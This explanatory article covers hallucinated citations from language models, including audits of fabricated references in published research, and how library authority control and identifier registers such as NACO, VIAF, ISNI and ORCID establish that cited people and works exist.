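# Making AI models refer to real works and people: what library authority control can teach

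## How a reference can fail, and how often model-written ones do

A bibliographic reference describes a work, usually by its authors, title, year and place of publication, so that a reader can find it and check what a writer took from it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes write references to works that do not exist. In other cases they give a real title the wrong authors, or credit a real scholar with an article that nobody wrote. Researchers usually call these errors hallucinated citations, and peer-reviewed journals have published a growing number of them since mid-2024.

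Libraries dealt with a related problem long before language models existed. If a catalogue lists one author under two spellings, or two authors under one name, readers miss books or find the wrong ones. Cataloguers address this through authority control, which means establishing one distinct heading or identifier for each person, body or work and using it consistently. How much this could help with language models depends on what goes wrong when a model writes a reference.

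### Writing a reference one token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Through training on trillions of words, it becomes good at predicting the next token. Resnik and Hosseini (2026) explain in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* that each token has a position in a space of many dimensions. Words that often occur together are near each other in this space, so "dog" is close to "puppy" and far from "dinosaur". When a user asks for a source, the model computes the probability of each possible next token, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

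A model produces a reference through the same loop. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model combines tokens associated with a research field, such as a surname like Vaswani, a venue like NeurIPS (a leading machine-learning conference) and some of the field's stock vocabulary. The model can't look anything up unless its developers have connected it to a search tool. This hardly matters for a very famous paper, because so many texts repeat its details in the same order that the most likely continuation is also the correct one. For a rarely cited paper, the most likely continuation may be only a plausible title or co-author.

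Every reference in a given style follows one template, which appears many times in the training text, so a neat reference shows only that the model has learned the template. Neatness used to be slightly better evidence that the cited work existed, since a person who typed out a volume and page number had usually got them from somewhere. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, made a similar point in a Chinese-language interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, saying that the older errors were mostly slips, such as a wrong page number, in references to real articles. Topaz had a personal reason to look into invented references. A chatbot that Topaz was using to polish a commentary inserted one, and Topaz missed it when checking the citations, but a journal editor queried it.

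Some parts of a reference go wrong more often than others. For *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine open-weight models (which anyone can download) write 108,000 references on computer-science topics. The models worked closed-book, meaning from trained memory, without search or a database. When a prompt asked for fifteen references at once, no model got the authors right more than 13.3% of the time, while accuracy on titles ranged from 11% to 40%. Asking for a different citation style changed the error rate in any field by less than four percentage points. These models are fairly small, so the percentages are a poor guide to how the best current models perform. But authors were the least accurate field in every model tested, so a model can get a title right and still attach the wrong names to it.

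### Four failures and three questions

An invented example helps to distinguish the possible failures. Suppose Marta Kellner and Ilse Brandt published "Seed dispersal by ants in alpine meadows" in 2014, and a student writing about this study asks a model for the reference.

The model might cite a 2016 article by Kellner and Brandt, "Ants as seed carriers above the tree line". In this example, the authors are real and the topic suits them, but there is no such article. A reference to a work or person that does not exist is a fabricated reference.

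Now suppose that Kellner also wrote a 2011 article about ants and seeds in lowland forest, and the model cites that one instead, with every detail correct. The reference is misidentified, meaning that it points to a real entity but not the intended one. Linking Kellner's name to the profile of another Marta Kellner, a chemist, would be the same mistake about a person.

If the model cites the 2014 meadow article but adds a third author who had nothing to do with it, the reference is corrupted, meaning that it identifies the right entity but gets details wrong. Lastly, the model might cite the meadow article correctly but attach it to the claim that ants carry seeds from one valley to the next, when the article reports distances of a few metres. That reference is unsupported because the work, though real and accurately cited, does not back the claim.

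Published papers contain many corrupted references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of the computing education literature, includes an example with a real title and venue but entirely wrong authors, all of them prominent scholars in the field. In *Hallucination Detector*, Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) worked with 100 confirmed bad references from papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Some gave an identifier that belonged to an unrelated paper on arXiv, a large preprint server. Others merged fields from several real papers into one. Models can invent authors as well as works. La Nación's *Un estudio detectó autores “fantasmas” de IA en publicaciones académicas* (2026) reported on a preliminary study that found 1,655 records crediting academic work to apparently fictitious authors.

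The line between a corrupted reference and a fabricated one is blurry. A reference with one wrong author still plainly means the same article, but when the authors, the venue and half the title are wrong, it is hard to say which article it means. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites Ansari's analysis of 100 bad NeurIPS references, which classed 66% as total fabrications and found several wrong fields in every one. Anyone who counts fabricated references therefore has to choose a cutoff. Xu and colleagues counted a reference as valid if its title was more than 90% similar to one they could find, whatever the authors' names. By that rule the computing education example is valid.

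The four failures involve three questions that people often merge: whether the entity exists, whether it is the intended one, and whether it supports the claim. A fabricated reference fails the first, a misidentified one the second, and an unsupported one the third. A corrupted reference can pass all three if the reader takes the time to work out which article is meant, though the wrong details make that harder.

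Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Citation integrity in the AI era*, propose that medical journals check references in three similar layers: existence, accuracy of the details, and support for the claim. Their middle layer doesn't quite test identity, because it compares the details with an authoritative record. Kellner's lowland forest article would pass, since its details match its own record. Only someone who knows which study the student was writing about could notice that it is the wrong article, and no database holds that information. Support is even harder to check, because someone has to read the article.

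### Why a failed search proves little

Looking up a reference can establish only whether the work or person exists, and it requires a register, which is any maintained list of established entities. Library authority files are registers, as are bibliographic databases such as PubMed, which covers biomedicine. Many registers assign each entry an identifier, a code that belongs to one entity alone. A journal article may have both a DOI (digital object identifier) and a PubMed identifier. Resolving a reference means finding the register entry that its name or identifier points to.

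The difficulty is coverage, the share of relevant real entities that a register contains. No single bibliographic database is complete, as Xu and colleagues point out, so an empty search result can mean either that the work is invented or that the register lacks it. Jung and colleagues list books, websites, guidelines and reports published outside journals as typical gaps, and they want a person to check when a search fails rather than treat the failure as proof of fabrication.

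*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrects the author's earlier report that 17.0% of the citations in fifty survey papers about language models could not be resolved, which İlter had taken as a sign of endemic fabrication. For the correction, İlter read the references from the papers' source files instead of their PDFs, never treated a failed lookup as proof that a work didn't exist, and checked the doubtful cases by hand. This found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 checkable ones, or 0.14%. None of the 939 citations that the first version had labelled phantoms was fabricated. One fault in that version was a search pattern that ran past the end of valid DOIs, which made them useless for a lookup. Nine of the 13 fabricated references combined a real work's subject with invented authors and an altered title or venue.

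### Two large audits

Zhenyue Zhao and five colleagues got around the problem of failed searches in an audit they posted as a preprint in May 2026. It covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections: arXiv, the biology preprint server bioRxiv, the social-science repository SSRN, and PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles. The team extracted each reference's title and searched for it in large scholarly databases. Some titles matched nothing even before people wrote papers with ChatGPT, and preLights' *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) explains that the team first had to establish this baseline of apparent hallucinations. They then used regression to estimate how far the unmatched share had risen above it. If 3.0% of titles had matched nothing before ChatGPT and 3.4% matched nothing now, only the extra 0.4 percentage points would count as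 hallucinated.

With this method, they estimate 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, which they describe as conservative. The rise began in mid-2024. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) lists the estimated rates for 2025: 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. Most of the increase comes from papers with a few such references each. Rates are higher in fields that adopted AI quickly, in papers whose wording shows signs of AI-assisted writing, and among small teams and early-career authors.

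Credit in the invented references is also uneven. Their authors are less likely than those of genuine references to match a real person's profile. Those who do match tend to be more productive and more highly cited, and more often have male names. This is roughly what a process that favours likely tokens would produce, because prominent scholars' names appear most often next to a field's vocabulary.

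Editors and moderators catch only some non-existent references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, whose job does not include auditing reference lists. The team also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there.

Topaz and colleagues published the other large audit as a letter in *The Lancet* in the same month. They examined only PubMed Central, from January 2023 to February 2026, and judged each reference separately. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), their system used each reference's identifier to fetch a record, then compared that record with the details in the citing paper. If the two disagreed and the mismatch survived a series of filters, the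 system searched for the title in four databases. The team counted the reference as fabricated if none of the databases had the title, and as a reference error if any did. A real article cited with another article's identifier would therefore count as a reference error.

An audit of peer-reviewed medical papers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained such a reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in January and early February 2026. Most of the affected papers had one or two, but in one article on a urological technique, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated and attributed to real urologists. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*.

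Zhao and colleagues report 146,932 fabricated references in a single year, while Topaz and colleagues report 4,046 in just over three years. Some of the gap is due to scope, since Zhao and colleagues include arXiv and SSRN, where the rates are higher. But a gap remains within PubMed Central, which both teams covered. Topaz and colleagues checked about 39 references per paper on average, so their rate for the last quarter of 2025, 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, is about 0.013% of references. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues for the same archive in 2025 is about twenty times higher.

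The most likely explanation is that Topaz and colleagues could check only some references. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that they left out every reference without a PubMed identifier, about 28.5 million of 125.6 million. (Badalova and Mayr say the condition was a DOI or a PubMed identifier, which makes little difference here.) An article that does not exist has no identifier of its own, so an invented reference could enter the check only if it carried a false identifier or one that belonged to another work. Most invented references are probably among those the team left out. The team also estimated that 91% of the system's positive findings were correct (its precision), but did not estimate what share of all fabricated references it caught (its recall).

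The larger number, 146,932, is an estimate, and nobody has confirmed those references individually. It assumes that without language models the unmatched share would have stayed near its earlier level. If authors also began to cite more web pages or obscure reports after 2023, the estimate is too high. The *Lancet* count is best treated as a minimum and the larger number as a rough total. Neither proves that a language model wrote any particular reference. Topaz and colleagues mention paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, as another possible source.

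The upward trend is much less doubtful than the level, because people who counted in different ways also found it. Xu and colleagues had sixteen people spend about a month on 2,530 suspicious citations from AI and security conferences. The share of papers with an invalid citation was 1.61% in 2025, up from an average of 0.89% over the previous five years. (All thirteen models that the team tested directly invented references, at rates from 14% to 95%.) In the Netherlands, the share of articles that cite non-existent publications has risen sevenfold since ChatGPT appeared, according to Cursor's *Growing number of phantom citations in scientific articles* (2026).

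All of these figures measure only whether the cited work exists. A misidentified or unsupported reference has a genuine title, so it passes these checks, and Zhao and colleagues think that citing a real work for a claim it does not make is the more common problem. Even the existence check may be getting less reliable, because a search for an invented title may now return a result. The same team found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that they could not link to any publication and that are listed only because other papers cite them.

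## How library catalogues establish that a person or work exists

Unlike the untraceable Google Scholar entries, a name in a library catalogue starts from a publication that bears it. The cataloguer, usually with the book or report on the desk, creates an authority record, which is the catalogue's entry for one person, body or work, and notes in it where the name appears on the publication. The record also contains the authorised heading, which is the one form of the name that the catalogue uses, along with variant names, links to related entities and the evidence for all of these.

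### From Cutter's rules to a shared file

Librarians had reasons to standardise names well before they had computers. Charles Ammi Cutter, librarian of the Boston Athenæum, published *Rules for a Printed Dictionary Catalogue* in 1876. He wanted a catalogue to let readers find a book whose author they knew and to show them everything the library had by that author. The second aim is harder, because a reader who finds three books under "Smith, J." has no reason to suspect that four more are listed under "Smith, John".

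In 1961, delegates from more than fifty countries met in Paris and agreed on what are now called the Paris Principles. They decided that a catalogue should show which works by an author and which editions of a work a library holds. They also recommended one uniform heading for each author, with references from the author's other names.

Libraries that followed these principles separately had to research many of the same names. In 1977 the Library of Congress and the US Government Printing Office agreed to maintain a shared authority file, and this grew into NACO, the Name Authority Cooperative Program. According to the Program for Cooperative Cataloging's *NACO Participants' Manual* (2020), NACO members have contributed more than 5.25 million name and series records to the file. Over 900 institutions, including national libraries, museums and archives, take part in the Program for Cooperative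 Cataloging's projects.

### Making a record

The city of Durango, Colorado, published a guide to choosing and caring for trees, shrubs and perennials. Its title page credits "City of Durango, Parks & Recreation Department, Forestry Division". The Program for Cooperative Cataloging uses the guide to show how a single publication can support a complete record. Suppose a cataloguer has the guide but has never come across the Forestry Division.

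The cataloguer first searches the shared file, because another library may already have established the division, perhaps under a slightly different name. For people, searching for the exact name is not enough, because a browse for "Smith, William Peter" can miss entries under "Smith, W.P.", "Smith, William P." and "Smith, Will". If the file has no entry, the cataloguer may then search the descriptions of books in a larger database, such as that of the library cooperative OCLC, to see how other publications give the name.

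As with other registers, a name's absence from the authority file is weak evidence that the person or work does not exist. Members do not have to submit a record for every name they encounter, and many names in the big shared databases have no name authority record (NAR), according to the Library of Congress' *FAQs on creating (NARs)*.

The cataloguer then chooses a heading, which for a person is based on the form of the name that appears most often on title pages. The cataloguer usually puts the surname first and may add a date, a fuller form of the name or an occupation. The heading for a body that is part of a larger one often begins with the larger body's name, so the heading for the Forestry Division begins with the name of the city.

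The cataloguer then adds variant names that readers might look under. The painter Edward Burne-Jones has the heading "Burne-Jones, Edward Coley, 1833-1898", and one of the variants begins with "Jones", for readers who search by the second half of the surname. Older cataloguing rules required certain variants, but RDA (Resource Description and Access), the standard that the Program adopted in 2012, makes them optional. A reader's chance of finding someone under an unusual form of their name therefore depends partly on how thorough the cataloguer was.

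Last comes the evidence, which goes into a field numbered 670 and called "source data found". The field numbers belong to MARC, the format in which libraries exchange records. In a number such as 110, the first digit gives the field's function and the other two give the kind of entity, so a person's heading is in field 100 and an organisation's in field 110. Cataloguers write 1XX when they mean the headings of every kind. The record for the Forestry Division looks like this:

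| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 110, authorised heading | Durango (Colo.). Forestry Division | The one form that the catalogue uses |
| 410, variant name | Durango (Colo.). Parks & Recreation Department. Forestry Division | Leads readers who look under the department to the heading |
| 510, "see also" link | Hierarchical superior: Durango (Colo.). Parks & Recreation Department | Connects the division to its parent body, which has a record of its own |
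| 670, source data found | Tree, shrub & perennial selection & care guide, 1989?: t.p. (City of Durango, Parks & Recreation Department, Forestry Division) | Gives the publication, its probable date, the place in it ("t.p." is the title page) and the wording found there |

Anyone who doubts the heading can check it against the guide's title page. The same kind of note can also record disagreement between sources. The Library of Congress' *FAQ on the 670 (Source Data Found) Field in Name Authority Records* gives the example of P.J. González Cuesta, whose initials are on the title page of a 1996 book. The back flap has "Pablo González Cuesta, born Seville, 1969", and OCLC's database has a third form, "González Cuesta, Pablo Juan". The notes give all three forms and where each came from.

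A heading gets its authority from the cataloguing rules and from the form of the name on publications. Some cataloguers also cite earlier catalogue records that use the same form, hoping to strengthen the heading, but the Library of Congress tells them that this adds no authority. Repetition affects a language model's output far more than it affects the authority of a heading.

Cataloguers may include a web address, but the Library also requires them to copy the relevant facts into the note, so that the evidence is still there if the website disappears.

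Cataloguers also record unsuccessful searches. Field 675 lists the sources they consulted that had nothing about the person or body, so the next cataloguer does not need to check them again.

New member libraries must qualify before they can add records without supervision. According to the Library of Congress, the training is currently a five-day workshop. A reviewer then checks the library's new records, and a formal quality review examines a set number of them for accuracy. A library that passes, typically within a year, becomes independent and no longer needs anyone outside it to approve its records. Most of its errors will therefore be found only when another cataloguer needs the same name and reads the evidence.

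### The uniqueness test

A heading can identify one person only if nobody else has the same heading. The Program considers some differences too small to distinguish two people, including those in capital letters, accents and most punctuation. Before comparing names, the software therefore normalises them to remove these differences.

The procedure below follows *Authority file comparison rules* (2007). These rules revise *Authority File Comparison Rules (NACO Normalization)* (1998), which the Library of Congress's Network Development and MARC Standards Office prepared and amended in 2001. In outline, the steps are:

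1. Take the complete name, including any dates, titles or fuller forms, and drop the parts that only describe a relationship, such as "Hierarchical superior".
2. Separate accented letters into a plain letter and an accent, and delete the accents. Replace special letters with ordinary ones, so that ø becomes O and þ becomes TH.
3. Turn all letters into capitals.
4. Replace hyphens, full stops, parentheses and most other punctuation with spaces. Keep the first comma in the main part of the name, and keep a few signs such as & and +. Delete square brackets.
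5. Reduce each run of spaces to a single space, and remove spaces at either end.
6. Compare the result with the other names in the file, after the same treatment, and apply the rules in the table.

| Field in the new record | Compared with | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised heading (1XX) | Any other authorised heading | Must differ |
| Variant name (4XX) | Any authorised heading, including its own | Must differ |
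| Variant name (4XX) | Any "see also" link (5XX) | Must differ |
| Variant name (4XX) | Another variant in the same record | Must differ |
| Variant name (4XX) | A variant in a different record | May match |
| "See also" link (5XX) | An authorised heading in another record | Must match |

In the simpler of two cases in Princeton University Library's *Duplicate headings and conflicts* (2018), two records have the headings "Smith-Jones, Barb" and "Smith Jones, Barb". Step 3 capitalises the letters and step 4 replaces the hyphen with a space, so both headings become SMITH JONES, BARB. Two authorised headings now match, which the rules forbid.

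In the other case, one record has the heading "Diaz Borges, José" and the variant "Diaz, José". A second record has the heading "Díaz, José". The two headings differ, but the first record's variant must also differ from the second record's heading. Step 2 removes the accents from í and é, and after step 3 both names read DIAZ, JOSE. The variant therefore conflicts with the authorised heading, and the cataloguer has to change one of them.

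An authorised heading points to one entry, but a name as people write it may point to several. The records for Anthony Potter and Thomas Potter may both include the variant "Potter, Tony", because a variant only directs a reader to a heading. Someone who looks up Tony Potter will find both entries and has to choose between them, since the catalogue has no rule for doing so.

The rule about "see also" links, by contrast, requires a match. A record's link to the Parks & Recreation Department is valid only if the department has its own authorised heading in exactly that form, apart from differences that normalisation removes.

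Princeton University's *Definition of conflict*, written under older cataloguing rules, distinguishes identical headings for different people from different headings for the same person. The normalisation test catches the first error but misses the second, because "Smith, William Peter" and "Smith, W.P." are different strings even if they belong to one author. Only the cataloguer's search can prevent such duplicates, so the Program wants cataloguers to search for more than the exact name.

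A match also doesn't establish that two names belong to the same person. Barb Smith-Jones and Barb Smith Jones have the same normalised string, whether they are one author with two records or two authors with similar names. *Authority file comparison rules* restricts the procedure to checking new names against an authority file. It excludes readers' searches and the matching of headings to descriptions of books, because "a single comparison form can never serve all such purposes". The procedure was not designed for checking a model's references either.

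Programmers have not always implemented the test in the same way, even for its proper purpose. In *NACO Normalization*, Hickey, Toves and O'Neill found inconsistencies between independently written versions. The rules have also changed. The 2001 table deleted apostrophes, so O'Neill became ONEILL. The 2007 table turns them into spaces, producing O NEILL. Two systems that follow different versions can therefore disagree about whether a name is new.

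### When two people share a name

When two people's headings conflict, the cataloguer adds a detail to one heading. Examples in the NACO manual include "Smith, John (Of Wells, Me.)", "Smith, John, 1844-1905" and "Smith, J. A. S. (John Alec Sydney)". The detail usually comes from the publication being catalogued. If the publication doesn't give enough information to tell the two people apart, the Library of Congress requires the cataloguer to look in other sources.

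If a cataloguer finds nothing about a new person, but the person already in the file with the same name is well documented, the cataloguer adds to the existing heading instead, under current policy in RDA Toolkit's *LC-PCC policy statements for authorized access point for person*. For example, the cataloguer might add a birth year to an established John Smith's heading so that the new John Smith can have the plain name.

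The case is harder when the other people with the name appear only in descriptions of books, have no authority records, and cannot be told apart from the newcomer. The Library of Congress then lets the cataloguer either make a separate authority record for each of the other people, if possible, or abstain and make no authority record at all. If the cataloguer abstains, the book still goes into the catalogue with its author's name as printed, but nobody certifies which person the name belongs to.

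Cataloguers used to have a third option. The United Nations, in guidance for its own catalogue, told them to use the same heading for all persons with the same name if no distinguishing trait was available. A code in the record then marked the name as undifferentiated. The NACO manual reproduces one such record, for "Stewart, John", which covers five people:

- the editor of *The Best of Tracks* (1975)
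- a lecturer in social administration at Lancaster, who wrote *Of No Fixed Abode* (1975)
- a former missionary and Belfast pastor, who wrote *Ulster D.V.* (1972)
- the subject of a book from 1827
- a television access officer at the British Film Institute, who edited *Made for Television* (1985)

Whoever worked on this record searched nine reference works for the John Stewarts and found nothing useful. The evidence notes come in pairs, one identifying which John Stewart is meant and one citing the publication. The record shows the uncertainty, and a reader can see that there are several people. But the heading doesn't distinguish them, so a link to it could mean any of the five. The Program for Cooperative Cataloging concludes that headings of this kind "failed as identifiers".

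Since November 2013, members have not been allowed to create undifferentiated records or add people to existing ones. The rule still applies. RDA Toolkit's *LC-PCC policy statements for undifferentiated name indicator* (2025) includes a policy dated March 2025 that instructs cataloguers not to treat any name as undifferentiated. Old records remain in the file until somebody has the information to split them. Princeton's *Undifferentiated personal names* (2019) explains that the cataloguer does this by creating a new record for the person and moving the relevant evidence notes into it. The cataloguer also notes the old record's number in the new one so that the split can be traced.

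RDA made the ban easier to follow by allowing more kinds of additions to a name. GPO's *Name Authorities* (2024), from the US Government Publishing Office (formerly the Printing Office), gives examples. The heading "Bowe, Alexander (Policy analyst)" includes the job title printed on the cover of Bowe's 2018 report on China. The heading "Badger, H. L., active 1967" combines the name on the title page of a 1967 publication on measuring laser output with the year of publication.

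"Active 1967" makes the heading unique but gives very little information about who Badger was. So if a library acquires a 1971 report by an H.L. Badger, the cataloguer must still decide whether this is the same person. The ban on undifferentiated names guarantees that each record has a unique heading, but whether each record describes exactly one person still depends on the evidence and the cataloguer's judgement.

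The facts that distinguish two people with the same name are also personal information. The Program for Cooperative Cataloging forbids members to record the physical addresses of living people, and warns them against inferring anyone's gender from a name or a picture. It has a standard note for cataloguers to use when they have removed a date of birth at the author's request. If only the birth date distinguished two authors, the cataloguer has to find another difference.

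The "person" in an authority record can be a bibliographic identity, meaning a name under which publications appear, rather than a single human being. John Camp also writes as John Sandford and has a record under each name. A "see also" link joins the two records and labels one name as the real identity and the other as the alternate one. But someone who simply changes their name keeps one record, usually with the latest name as the heading. The manual also includes "Elizabeth I, Queen of England, 1533-1603 (Spirit)", a form of heading that cataloguers use for communications attributed to the dead.

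An authority record is good evidence that a publication bears a certain name, but a title page cannot show whether a real person of that name wrote the text. A cataloguer who receives a book by an invented author has little reason to doubt that the author exists.

### Works and editions

Works raise a similar problem, because one work can appear under several titles and dates. Isabel Allende's novel *La casa de los espíritus* came out in Spain in 1982, and an English translation, *The House of the Spirits*, followed in 1985 from a different publisher. A reader checking whether a library has the novel would probably count either book.

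RDA draws on the Library Reference Model, an international scheme that separates four levels:

- A **work** is the distinct creation, in this case the novel itself.
- An **expression** is one version of its content, such as the Spanish text or the English translation.
- A **manifestation** is a particular publication of an expression, such as the 1985 English edition.
- An **item** is a single copy on a shelf.

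In everyday speech, "edition" usually means a manifestation, though a heavily revised edition may also count as a new expression. Authority records cover the two upper levels, works and expressions. Bibliographic records describe manifestations, giving details such as the publisher and date.

The heading for a work by one author consists of the author's heading and a preferred title, such as "Allende, Isabel. Casa de los espíritus". A catalogue can group the Spanish and English editions if the bibliographic records for both include this heading. For an expression, the cataloguer adds details such as the language. The manual gives the heading "Talmud Yerushalmi. Nezikin. Selections. German" for a German version of selections from one part of the Jerusalem Talmud. Works with the same title need additions to distinguish them, as do people with the same name. The heading for the 1929 Geneva Convention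 includes its exact date because several conventions have that name.

Cataloguers can use sources other than a copy of the work as evidence for it. In the example record for Allende's novel, the cataloguer cites a 2003 book about her by Karen Castellucci Cox as the source for the year Allende began writing the novel.

Many works have no authority record. The Library of Congress requires one for its own catalogue only in a few situations: when the cataloguer needs to record a variant title or the research behind the heading, or when a book is about another work that the library's database doesn't describe. Otherwise the bibliographic record is usually sufficient, so the authority file is not a complete list of existing works. For most books, the main evidence of existence is a bibliographic record that somebody made with a copy in hand.

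Journal articles are a larger gap, because library catalogues generally describe a journal as a whole and leave its articles to bibliographic databases and DOI registries, which have their own standards of evidence. An ordinary library catalogue, however good its authority control, would therefore not have covered most of the fabricated references in the medical audit by Topaz and colleagues.

The distinction between works and editions is still useful for checking references. Suppose a model cites Allende's novel under its Spanish title but gives the publisher and year of the English translation. The reference identifies the right work but mixes details from two expressions of it, so it is corrupted. A reference that gave only the English edition's details would be correct, even though its title and date would differ from those in the record for the first Spanish edition. Software that compares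 a reference with only one record can't tell these cases apart. It needs data showing which records describe the same work, and someone must have established that beforehand.

### What keeps invented names out

Four features of this system do the most to exclude invented names and keep real ones distinct. None depends on paper or the MARC format, so designers of another register could adopt them.

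The most important rule is that a cataloguer must cite a source for a name before creating a record, however plausible the name is. Some older records are exceptions. They contain the note "Substitute", which means that the Library of Congress converted them without any evidence note. Members also make preliminary records from an existing description of a book when they don't have the book itself. A record from the US Government Publishing Office, for "Whitehead, Joan M.", cites a search of OCLC's database that found three forms of the name. If the earlier descriptions in that database were wrong, the new record would probably repeat the mistake. Even a source from the publisher can be unreliable. Cataloguers often work from proofs before a book comes out, and the Library of Congress finds that headings made this way need changing more often.

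The uniqueness test applies to every new record, whoever wrote it. A careless cataloguer can give weak evidence for a heading, but if they give two people the same heading, software can detect the conflict. The test takes little computation because it compares only strings, but this also means it can't detect a false name. An invented author with an unusual surname would pass easily.

Cataloguers also must not create links to missing entries, which they call blind references, so making one record can require making others. To make the record for Durango's Forestry Division, the cataloguer has to make sure that the city and its Parks & Recreation Department also have records. The GPO describes a case where this took research. A cataloguer working on a report about the Elwha River by the fisheries division of a federal wildlife office learned that the division had since become a separate office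 with a new name. The new office needed its own record before the division's record could link to it, but its name was not in the report. The cataloguer used the office's web page and an email from its administrative assistant as evidence.

The last feature is that a known party can correct mistakes. Any NACO member may change any heading, but the RDA Toolkit policy lists a limited set of reasons for changing an established personal heading, including a factual error, a conflict with another name, a death date to complete a birth date, and a request from the person concerned. A cataloguer who only discovers an author's birth year is supposed to record it in the evidence notes and leave the heading unchanged, because libraries around the world use the shared file and may have to update their own records whenever a heading changes.

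When a heading changes, the cataloguer normally keeps the old form as a variant if it was once correct, so "Moscow (R.S.F.S.R.)" still leads to "Moscow (Russia)". The cataloguer leaves out an old form that contained a wrong date or a typing error. Members add new evidence notes after the old ones and don't routinely delete a note just because later evidence has made it irrelevant, so later readers can see what evidence the earlier cataloguer had.

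Only the Library of Congress can cancel a record. It usually does so because two records describe the same person or body. The member who finds them recommends which to keep, generally the one with more information. If they are equally good, the official advice is "Do not agonize over the choice!" The member copies anything useful into the record being kept and sends both record numbers to the Library, which removes the duplicate.

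## Shared identifiers and the limits of what a register proves

The Library of Congress can remove a duplicate record only from the file that NACO members share. The national libraries of Germany and Japan keep files of their own, so one novelist may have a record in each country, with the name in a different spelling or script. Most journal articles are in no authority file at all. Several international registers fill these gaps by assigning identifiers that catalogues, publishers and databases everywhere can use. Five of them matter most for references:

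| Register | What it identifies | Who makes an entry | What the identifier shows by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIAF (Virtual International Authority File) | People, organisations, works and some places | Software, from records that libraries supply | At least one library has a record for the name |
| ISNI (International Standard Name Identifier) | Public identities of people and organisations | Registration agencies and contributing organisations | The database treats this identity as distinct from the others |
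| ORCID | Researchers | The researcher | Somebody opened an account |
| ISBN (International Standard Book Number) | Particular editions of books | The publisher | A publisher gave a number to an edition, perhaps one still in preparation |
| DOIs registered through Crossref | Articles, preprints, chapters and other documents | The publisher or repository | A Crossref member registered a description and a link |

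A cataloguer who adds a name to the NACO file has to cite evidence for it, and usually has nothing to gain from adding it. VIAF and ISNI reuse a lot of this work. ORCID, the ISBN system and Crossref instead let researchers and publishers describe themselves and their own publications. These systems can cover a new article the day it appears, but nobody independent has to look at the record first.

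### Joining the libraries' files

OCLC runs VIAF, and software makes nearly all of its entries. Hickey and Toves (2014), in *Managing Ambiguity In VIAF*, describe how it worked when 36 institutions were contributing 38 million name records. Every month the software compared all the records again and sorted them into clusters, each meant to contain every library's record for one entity. In outline, it took four steps:

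1. Add to each authority record the titles, dates, co-authors and ISBNs from the descriptions of books linked to it.
2. Compare records from different libraries that have the same surname, and link two of them if the names are compatible and other details agree, such as a title or the dates of birth and death.
3. Gather all the records that are connected by links, directly or through other records, into one group.
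4. Divide each group into clusters, starting with sets of records that all link to one another and adding to them only where nothing conflicts.

The last step is necessary because a chain of reasonable links can join two different people. Suppose one library lists an author with the dates 1910–1980, a second lists the same name with "1910–", and a third lists it with 1910–1970. The second record fits both of the others, but the first and third can hardly describe the same person. In 2014, about 3.5 million provisional groups contained this or a similar conflict, which the software then had to resolve.

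OCLC aimed for fewer than 1% of the pairs of records within a cluster to describe different entities. A check of 300 random pairs found no errors, but if 1% of all pairs were wrong, a sample that size would still contain no errors about one time in twenty. The check also could not detect the opposite error, two clusters for one person. VIAF's designers accepted more of these duplicates to avoid false links. A record with a name but no dates or titles often stayed in its own cluster because it had too little information to match.

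Errors in a library's own file also affect the result. If a cataloguer attaches one woman's book to the record of another woman with the same name, VIAF then uses the book's title as evidence when matching the second woman's record. Libraries commonly use VIAF to write new records, so the records in a cluster may not confirm each other independently.

OCLC can correct a cluster by adding a record to a special file that overrides the matching, for example to separate Homer from the "Pseudo-Homer" to whom scholars assign some doubtful works. That file had fewer than 300 entries in 2014. Outsiders can also suggest corrections. In a discussion on Wikipedia's *Authority control/VIAF* page, someone answering for VIAF wrote that a trustworthy person's suggestion would probably be enough for a merger, and added, "We merge on weaker evidence than that."

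ISNI relies more on people. It has one central database, but Gatenby and MacEwan (2017) explain that its founders thought full centralisation unmanageable and relied on a network of registration agencies to collect good data and tell identities apart. According to IANA, which maintains the official lists of internet naming schemes, an applicant for an ISNI must supply enough information to distinguish the identity from others in the system. Under ISNI's usage guidelines (2016), a name entered through the web interface gets only a provisional number at first.

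A quality team from the British Library and the Bibliothèque nationale de France handles the difficult cases. Its tasks include splitting and merging records and notifying organisations whose data contained an error, so that they can correct their own files (ISNI Quality Team, 2019). When two numbers turn out to belong to one identity, ISNI keeps the unused number as an alias for the preferred one, so older references still work.

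An ISNI does not prove that a person of that name ever lived. Agatha Christie has one ISNI under her own name, for her detective novels, and another under Mary Westmacott, the name on her romances. Fictional and legendary characters can also have ISNIs, according to Lyrasis' *Tips, helpful hints, etc., for using and editing the ISNI database*.

### Researchers who register themselves

Anyone can open an ORCID account and fill in their own jobs, degrees and publications. ORCID (2022) describes its safeguards. Each item on a record shows who added it, and universities, publishers and other member organisations can add items with the researcher's permission. Anyone can dispute false data, and software checks for obvious spam. ORCID locks disputed and suspicious records, which takes them out of use until someone corrects or withdraws them.

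According to ORCID's *Moving upstream*, ORCID doesn't validate the items in a record itself. It puts a green tick beside those that come directly from a validated source. An ORCID iD with a list of self-reported articles is therefore weak evidence that a researcher exists, while an employment entry from a university is much better evidence.

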